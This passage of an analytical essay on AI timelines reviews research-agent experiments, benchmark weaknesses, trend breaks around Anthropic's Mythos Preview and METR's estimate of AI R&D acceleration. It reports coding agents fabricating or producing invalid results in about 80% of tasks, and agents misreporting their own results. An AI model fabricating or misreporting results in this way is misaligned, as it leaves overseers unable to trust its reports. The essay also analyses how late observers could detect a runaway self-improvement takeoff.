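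*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model is suited to. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented GPUs for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

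The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped these after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither started over in the remaining days. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

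GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, attempted one of the same projects and failed in much the same way, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. But both agents exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have got the papers rejected, and the graders mainly complained about specific errors that other researchers can check.

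Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance of even a weak acceptance, so the rejections weren't surprising. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. So the agents' skill at engineering was a bigger surprise than the rejections.

The evidence on AI agents' honesty is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in their final papers, and the lead agent caught five false claims by its helpers. But *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces another test of research agents, cites an earlier study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. The most recent models also fall short on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models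 tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models still fail at some tasks that most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score counts a family only if the model answers each of its four questions correctly on all four tries. On that measure, the five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

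If Astra's mistakes were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did better because its mistakes came mostly from a few questions it repeatedly failed, rather than from general inconsistency. In four tries, it answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once and 97.5% correctly every time. For the average model in the test, about half the shortfall came from questions it never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

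Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 91% correctly on the original question in each family, though nobody asked them to repeat it. The models differed from people in where they failed. They misread images in 73% of their wrong answers, mostly by misjudging positions or miscounting objects. Thinking for longer hardly helped with visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

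### How long have weaknesses lasted?

Several weaknesses that once drew attention have closed quickly, or nearly closed.

| Weakness | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 18 months |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70–79% on the standard setup, November 2026 | 8 months |
| Improving at a board game through practice | No improvement in 30 games, mid-2026 | Substantial improvement in 10 games, late 2026 | About half a year |
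| Easy questions, 16 right answers in a row | 83%, for an OpenAI model released in September 2026 | 92%, for its successor in November 2026 | 2 months |

The board game result bears on the argument that AI lacks a key ability, learning on the job. In the summer, Kirgis and colleagues cited the earlier failure as support for their findings. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Ten games is much less practice than six months in a job, but learning from either takes the same general ability.

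Today's weaknesses may close more slowly than earlier ones did, because many of those that close quickly are already gone. Imagine 100 known weaknesses, of which 80 last an average of one year and 20 last an average of ten. After two years, about 73 have closed, 95% of them from the short-lived group. Of the 27 still open, about 16 are from the long-lived group. The chance that a randomly chosen open weakness will close within a year has fallen from 52% at the start to 31%.

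Humanity's First Exam avoids part of this problem by collecting questions that models failed between May and July 2026 and then testing mostly newer models on them. The best newer models now get nearly all of them right. But a question qualified if any model in a panel of five to seven made even one mistake in four tries, and the panel included small, cheap models. Stronger models could probably already answer many of the questions when they were collected, so the exam also exaggerates how fast models overcome their failures.

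Some weaknesses last. Language models have long tended to answer the familiar version of a riddle when somebody has changed a detail. Kirgis and colleagues note that models still hadn't mastered a benchmark of trick questions while they were mastering much more technical benchmarks. In November, answering the familiar version of a question and accepting false premises together still accounted for 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam.

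It isn't yet known whether AI's poor research judgement is improving, because neither research experiment has been repeated with the newest models. One reason to expect quick improvement is that AI reviewers identified many of the same flaws in the agents' papers as the human graders did. This gives some support to 80,000 Hours' idea of using AI to grade open-ended work in training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and one of the outside AI reviewing tools had recommended accepting early drafts.

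### Does every weakness have to close?

By definition, an AI with an important weakness is not a superintelligence. If people had to fix every weakness themselves, the date of superintelligence would depend on the weakness that took longest to fix. The argument for early dates is that people only have to build an AI that is good enough at AI research, and it can then fix the remaining weaknesses.

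The policy writer Dean Ball gives the assumptions behind this view in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. One is that AI research consists largely of work like speeding up complex software and designing and testing training experiments, and another is that much of this work is software engineering. Under those assumptions, an AI that can't count mugs could still take over most of the research.

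Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, wrote a timeline to show what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to come true. In the timeline, AIs quickly fix the remaining weaknesses in their engineering skills in late 2026 and take over all AI research two months later. Their skills in other fields lag behind, then catch up within weeks as AIs learn to master new subjects from less data. Greenblatt gave the whole prediction only a 6% chance of coming true.

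Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one. To see why a few weaknesses might matter less than people expect, suppose there are exactly 60 tasks, each taking an equal share of researchers' time, and AI makes some of them 20 times faster while people do the others at the old speed. If 30 tasks still need people, research goes 1.9 times as fast. If six do, it goes 6.9 times as fast, and if only one does, about 15 times. Research can therefore speed up a great deal before the last weakness closes, although the last few have a large effect on how fast it gets. (This ignores any shortage of computing power.)

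A small experiment shows that people working with AI are already getting faster, even though the AI is imperfect. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the task had a clear, measurable goal, and people supplied the judgement.

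A sceptic could reply that AI may not be able to fix its own weaknesses so easily. In the podcast debate *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel explains why he has historically doubted that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence within about a year. He expected progress to depend on computing power and on data from human experts, and he thinks that data is behind most of today's progress. If AI needs expert examples for every new skill, automated researchers could fix its weaknesses only as fast as companies could collect those examples.

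Poor judgement is a harder problem than poor vision, because an AI needs judgement to fix its weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues tried a small version of such a fix by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of their agents' early failures and asking it to improve the software that ran the agents. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the basic problems. This was one informal attempt with a model that Anthropic had restricted, but it comes closer than any benchmark to testing whether AI can fix its other weaknesses.

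People could keep supplying the judgement for a while, as they did in METR's experiment, and AI progress might still accelerate. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be on the critical path, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from improving measurable scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's November assessment as finding no bottleneck so far that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. The argument that AI needs to overcome only some of its weaknesses is therefore a strong account of how a takeoff could begin, but a weaker one of how it would finish, since at some point AI would have to improve at things that people can't easily score or demonstrate.

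### Which weaknesses should move the date?

A weakness is evidence for later dates if it would slow down AI research or be hard for AI researchers to fix, regardless of how silly the mistake looks.

| Weakness | Effect on automated AI research | Weight as evidence for later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments and abandoning failed approaches | Wastes scarce computing power, and AI needs this skill to fix its other weaknesses | High |
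| Misreporting its own results | People have to check everything, which uses up the time saved | High |
| Failing to make a known method work | Slows down even research that people direct | Fairly high |
| Learning little from practice | Limits long projects, but recent models have improved | Moderate |
| Miscounting objects in pictures | Little, since most of the work is text and code | Low before automation, higher after it |
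| Dense writing and ignored page limits | An editor can fix most of it | Low |

Reliability belongs in more than one row. If any mistake in a 100-step project ruined it, an AI that got each step right 98% of the time would finish only 13% of such projects. Most research isn't like that, because a failed program usually gives an error message and the AI can try again. But a mistake in interpreting an experiment can go unnoticed, so occasional errors of judgement do more damage than occasional errors in code.

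Even the weaknesses with high weight should move a forecast only a little, because most people expected them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will take over AI research before 2030. They think an AI has a 20% chance of matching SDPO in 2026 if that will happen, and a 5% chance if it won't. The failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84, which lowers the forecast to 27%. A success would have raised it to 63%. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues both plan further tests. A failure by newer models would be less expected, so it should lower the forecast by more than the first one did.

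## When does a surprise mean the trend has changed?

A model's above-trend score may be a fluke, a one-time gain or the start of faster progress. These explanations imply very different dates for superintelligence, but they are hard to tell apart when the score first comes out.

### Noise, jump or slope

Suppose AI has been gaining 15 points a year on some scale, an important milestone is 45 points away, and a new model does better than expected. If the result was noise, the milestone is still three years away. If it was a one-time jump of 7.5 points, the remaining 37.5 points take 2.5 years. If growth has doubled to 30 points a year, the 45 points take 1.5 years. The table adds a more distant milestone and counts from December 2026.

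| What happened | Milestone 45 points away | Milestone 120 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 years (December 2029) | 8 years (December 2034) |
| One-time jump of 7.5 points | 2.5 years (June 2029) | 7.5 years (June 2034) |
| Doubled slope | 1.5 years (June 2028) | 4 years (December 2030) |

The jump brings the milestone forward by half a year no matter how far away it is, while the doubled slope halves the wait. Distinguishing between them therefore matters most to people who expect superintelligence in the 2030s or later.

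Some jumps in capability don't make later milestones arrive sooner. A company that trains an unusually large model may only be using computing power a few months earlier than it otherwise would have. In that case, its next models improve slowly until the old trend catches up.

A trend can also steepen temporarily, which amounts to a jump spread over a longer period. *METR Time Horizons* considers what happens if time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. They end up about ten times as long as they would have been, which keeps AI roughly two years ahead of the original trend.

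Noise in a model's score can be large. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide, which is nearly half a year of progress at 15 points a year. People also talk most about the most surprising results, which are the most likely to be partly luck. If each new model has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring far above trend by luck, and companies release 20 models in a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

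The errors are probably worst for the newest models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

It takes longer to tell a jump from a new slope than to rule out noise. Suppose the error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the slope doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, AI will be 6 points ahead of the old trend after about five months, which makes noise an unlikely explanation. But a 6-point jump would look the same then. After another five months, the new slope would put AI 12 points ahead, while a jump would still have it only 6 points ahead.

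### Weighing one unusual year against a long trend

A forecaster who can't yet tell what happened still has to give a date. Suppose many earlier models put the slope at 15 ± 3 points a year, and the latest year's models put it at 28 ± 6. If the true slope has never changed, both figures are estimates of the same number, and the standard method weights each by 1 divided by the square of its error. The long trend's error is half as large, so it counts four times as much:

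(4 × 15 + 1 × 28) ÷ 5 = 17.6.

Reaching the milestone 45 points away would then take 2.6 years instead of three, which is a small change given that AI improved almost twice as fast as usual that year.

The calculated change to the forecast is too small for anyone who thinks the slope can change. The calculation treats the unusual year as a noisy measurement of a fixed slope, so it gives the old data full weight. If something has sped up progress, the old data mostly describe the slower period before the change.

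To allow for that, say the forecaster began the year with a 20% chance that the slope would change, and expected a changed slope to be about 30 ± 8. An observed slope of 28 is 4.3 times as likely if the slope changed as if it didn't, so the odds of a change rise from 0.25 to 1.07, a probability of 52%. The best estimate of the slope is 28.7 if it changed and 17.6 if it didn't. Weighting each estimate by its probability gives an average of 23.4.

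| Chance of a change, before the unusual year | Chance afterwards | Average slope | Average wait for 45 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 17.6 | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 18% | 19.7 | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 52% | 23.4 | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 81% | 26.6 | 1.8 years |

So the forecast depends heavily on how often trends in AI change. The growth rate of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has clearly changed once since 2022, when it nearly doubled in April 2024. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that this change came mainly from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024, but its rate roughly doubled in late 2025. One change per company in about four years is a tiny sample, and people noticed the changes only by looking at the charts. Still, it makes a 20% chance of a change each year a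 more natural starting point than 5%.

### How soon could anyone recognise an acceleration?

Li and colleagues calculated how early an observer could recognise a runaway takeoff like the one in their 16.65-month illustration. In their model, progress comes as separate ideas, each of which improves software by the same percentage. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate if progress is steady, but if it is accelerating, each idea shortens the expected wait for the next.

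The test is deliberately easy for the observer, who sees every idea, knows the starting rate and knows what kind of acceleration to look for. The observer decides once whether the rate has accelerated, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average months before deciding | Average months left before runaway growth | 5–95% range for months left |
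|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

Evidence accumulates slowly at first, because ideas arrive at random and the first few waits are nearly the same length in both cases. After n ideas, the total evidence is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³, where ℓ is the proportional rise in the arrival rate from each idea. For small ideas, the number needed is therefore about

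3.2 ÷ ℓ^(2/3).

If each idea has an eighth of the effect, the observer needs four times as many ideas to decide. But ideas that small arrive about eight times as often, so the observer decides sooner.

When progress comes in doublings, the observer needs to see nine of them. By then software is about 500 times as efficient as it was at the start, ideas are arriving 11 times as fast, and there are probably only a few weeks to three months left. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a government that needs a year to respond would have to start while each doubling still took at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with doublings that take 4.5 months, so that deadline would have passed before the first observation.

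Real observers have a harder job. If they don't know the starting rate, they probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. The results also assume that the acceleration began when the record did. Someone who checks a chart after every release for years doesn't know when a change might begin, and will have more false alarms. Outsiders also see only a few finished models a year, so they miss most of the small ideas that would make early detection possible.

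These limits apply to someone who watches only the timing of improvements. People can also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much faster a company's researchers are working.

The speed-up of 2024 suggests that delays of this length are realistic. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. METR mentioned a possible speed-up the following March, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this was based on only six data points. It also notes that METR's update in January 2026, 15 months after the change, confirmed the speed-up.

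### Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". Mythos Preview was about six months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

Anthropic measured the change by fitting one straight line to its models before a chosen break and another to those after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second line was fitted to so few models that its slope was mostly one jump expressed as an annual rate. The projection in the spring that time horizons might double every month was based on a factor between these two, about three.

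Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations. Mythos Preview might have been a fluke, or an unusually large model. AI might have been learning general skills that would make each further gain easier, or Anthropic's researchers might have become much faster with AI's help. Todd thought the first two most plausible. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large, and no company can make its models five times larger every two months.

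AI's help to researchers seemed too small to explain the jump. Todd reports an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the advances to human research.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported the view that size was responsible. It came from a smaller line of models and scored 1.0 point above Anthropic's old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But it was weak evidence about the trend's slope, because it came out only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon to have gained much from any faster research that Mythos Preview made possible.

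Other measures showed jumps of different sizes. Todd calculated that if Mythos Preview was as far ahead as the AECI indicated, its 80% time horizon should be about six hours. METR's figure in May was just over three hours, still about three times Opus 4.6's. *How good is Mythos?* concludes that results on some cybersecurity tests are as consistent with a model exactly on trend as with one several months ahead.

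Evidence from outside the benchmarks was more striking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* looked at 21 organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number of serious vulnerabilities the organisations disclosed was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of the rise may have come from people searching harder, since the companies using Mythos Preview had joined a programme to find such flaws.

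By November the competing explanations had made clearly different predictions. Starting from about 161 for Mythos Preview in April, seven more months should have brought Anthropic's best public model to roughly these AECI scores:

| Explanation | Predicted score, early November |
|---|---|
| The jump fades and AI returns to the old trend | 163 |
| The jump lasts, and growth continues at the old 13.6 points a year | 169 |
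| Growth continues at 28.8 points a year | 178 |
| Growth continues at 67.4 points a year | 200 |

*Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 actually scored 179.4 and that Anthropic already has an internal model at 186.3. (Seth Lifland is not Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project.) Forecasters who expected the jump to fade were 16 points too low, more than a year of progress at the old pace, while those who extended the steepest line were about 20 points too high.

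The starting score of 161 was read off a chart, and one commenter in Seth Lifland's thread suspects that Anthropic has changed how it weights the tests. The commenter cites the 177.1 Anthropic had reported for Mythos 5.2, which was released alongside Fable 5.2. With 177.1 as the starting score, the same prediction would still be closest.

The new slope was hard to see in between. METR's June tests were consistent with Mythos 5 being "roughly on-trend". Another commenter in the same thread infers from Anthropic's later data that Mythos 5 came from the same initial training as Mythos Preview, and a second model built on the same base adds little evidence about whether progress has sped up. Mythos 5.2 was more informative, because METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

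The change at Mythos Preview is probably best described as a jump followed by a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of the AECI scores with different trend lines. A jump alone didn't fit, but a jump and a slope 1.63 times the old one fit quite well. The change in 2024 had the same shape. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, the best overall fit had reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast.

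Whether a jump accompanied the steeper slope makes little difference to the forecast for a nearby milestone, but it matters more for a distant one. In the invented example, a 7.5-point jump with a slope 1.63 times as steep covers the 45 points in 1.5 years, the same as a doubled slope with no jump. Covering 120 points takes 4.6 years with the jump and the smaller increase in slope, and 4 years with the doubled slope.

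### When to trust the trend, and when to trust the surprise

A long trend deserves more weight if it covers many models and its causes are still in place. Anthropic's earlier trend line was based on eight models, so one more could hardly change it. If computing power and staff are growing as before and nothing else has changed, capability should keep growing as before.

A surprise deserves less weight if its cause can't continue. The sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may be an example. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the improvement came from a backlog, and the pace should fall once OpenAI has used it up. gw treats this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, not as an established fact.

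A surprise is more likely to mean the trend has changed if its cause continues. Companies kept improving reasoning models after the first ones, and the faster trend of 2024 lasted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change at Anthropic. This weakens the argument that Anthropic was only using computing power sooner than it otherwise would have, though Mythos Preview may still have been unusually large.

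A proposed cause should explain the timing of a jump, because causes are easy to think of after the event. Help from AI can't explain much of a jump that came before AI was helping much, but it could explain why the faster pace lasted through the autumn. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. If so, the faster pace could continue for some time, but there would be less reason to expect it to increase further.

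Agreement among independent measures counts for more than a large change in one of them. Lewis's objection to capability scales has less force if differently built scales change slope at the same time. By this test, the evidence for a recent change is weaker. On Epoch AI's public index, Fable 5.2 scores 173, which is 19 points more than Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. GPT-5 scored 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 14 months earlier, a rate of 17 points a year. Comparing pairs of models is crude, but across all companies there is no sign of a second doubling. This suggests that Anthropic's speed-up came partly from catching up with other companies and overtaking them.

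Past surprises can help forecasters judge how large a change to believe. Extreme rates calculated from two or three models, such as monthly doublings, have faded quickly, while changes of up to about twofold seen across many models have lasted a year or more.

Faster growth that persists is the strongest evidence that the trend has changed, but it takes time to observe. The forecaster who gave a 52% chance to a new slope after one year of 28-point growth should raise that to 76% after a second such year, or lower it to 17% if growth falls back to 15 points. Waiting for the second year before changing the forecast at all would be a mistake, because if the slope has doubled, the milestone now 45 points away will be only six months away by then.

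## How much should the finding of faster progress at Anthropic move timelines?

Several forecasters moved their dates to 2027 without waiting for a second year of fast growth. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speed-up is due to AI. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly solid, but the argument from that to a date in 2027 is much weaker, because it depends on numbers that Anthropic removed from the report or that nobody has measured.

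### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica adds that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR runs on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

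METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of its numbers come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
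| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 |

The figure for all developers falls just outside the interval for Anthropic alone. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up probably isn't real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated: the best models get nearly everything right. On the S-shaped curve behind indices of this kind, going from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much capability as going from 50% to 51%. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly shift the newest models' scores, which determine the recent slope.

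Data from unreleased models weaken the case that the faster progress was a one-time jump. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace then stayed the same. Adding the internal models rules that out and raises the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. But dprkay suspects that two of the internal models are different versions of public ones, because they have the same dates. If so, the chart has fewer independent points than it appears to.

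Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the removed evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

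Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate a figure of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

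A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's filing to go public says that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold. These estimates agree, but they all rest on one company's data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

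### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and has seen only the public version, from which Anthropic removed some evidence.

The first separates the two parts of effective compute, better algorithms and training compute. Say algorithms normally provide two thirds of the growth and training compute one third. If training compute stays on its old trend, algorithms have to provide

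2 − 1/3 = 5/3

of the old total, which is 2.5 times their usual contribution. If they normally provide half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and about how much of it comes from AI.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra compute, progress that is 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

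The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. For example, if research inputs had to triple every year to sustain the old pace, they have to grow ninefold to sustain twice that pace. Hiring and new chips still provide one tripling, so AI has to provide another each year, which is a factor of about 1.7 every six months. Six months of this would raise the range from 4–9 to 7–16. Cotra settles on roughly 10, with a wide margin either way.

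A tenfold uplift in this sense is much more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. If the faster progress speeds up later progress in turn, simple extrapolation from a tenfold uplift leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's staff report a similar number. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the answer had reached 12. But METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

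*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests claims of large AI uplift by asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. Under a model by Ryan Greenblatt, someone whom AI makes seven times as fast should prefer losing 91% of their experiment compute to losing the AI, and a company of such researchers should prefer firing 98% of them to losing the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

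OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount, and Tadepalli calculates that both imply an uplift of about 1.3. That probably underestimates AI's whole contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the question measures only the improvement since then. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the true uplift to be 10.

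### What eight times as much code implies

Records of how much code people write provide a check that doesn't depend on their impressions of their own speed. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, a METR researcher used this figure to estimate the research uplift.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI hasn't helped with anything else. If coding and other work have equal weight, in the same kind of equation as Cotra's second step, the uplift is

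√8 ≈ 2.8.

The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes than this equation assumes. If researchers can't replace other work with code, they will spend the time they save on other work, so only an enormous coding speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. If they can replace it, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough. But a coding speed-up of a given size also helps research less when code can't replace other work, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

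The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines (range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing eight by 1.8 lowers the uplift to 2.1. If half of what remains is code that hardly anyone needed, such as an extra dashboard, the uplift falls to 1.5. The researcher's best guess was around 2.5.

This undermines Cotra's third step more than the first two. By the same equation, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundred times as much useful code, so AI would have to be speeding up reading, thinking and planning too, which it may be doing to some extent. The code figures are several months older than METR's assessment, and output per person had more than tripled in the two quarters before. An uplift of 4 or 5 by October therefore seems possible, but 10 is hard to reconcile with these figures unless AI suddenly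 began helping much more with the rest of the job.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and most of the reasons for it are redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but Tadepalli points out that METR didn't rule out growth in the compute used for experiments.

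Anthropic had a good reason to run more experiments, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more computing power to test them. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no extra help.

The table extends that calculation to show how much labour uplift is needed to explain a given speed-up. It uses Greenblatt's weights (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute), assumes that algorithms normally provide two thirds of progress, and leaves out Cotra's third step.

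| Experiment compute, compared with its trend | Uplift needed for progress 1.4 times as fast | Uplift needed for progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 times | None | 2.2 |

So the uplift of 2.8 from the code figures could nearly account for doubled progress if Anthropic also had twice the usual experiment compute. No outsider knows whether it did. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), research compute grows in proportion to AI's uplift, and AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

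AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra experiments too, since nobody would have had time to run them without it. But the source of the gain matters for forecasting, because a company that uses a third of its computing power for experiments can double that share only once.

Hiring may also have contributed to the faster progress. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom described it as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

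METR thinks that factors other than AI influenced the speed-up in late 2025, while AI accounts for most of it now, which is hard to reconcile with the AECI chart's single straight line through the whole period. If AI alone made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, and the total was 1.9 both times, the other factors must have shrunk from about 1.6 to about 1.1 just as AI's contribution grew. Some one-time gains may have run out during the summer, AI's share may be smaller than METR thinks, or the line may not be straight. dprkay leans towards the last explanation, estimating that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. That would be worse news than a steady twofold speed-up, because the pace would still be rising.

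### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

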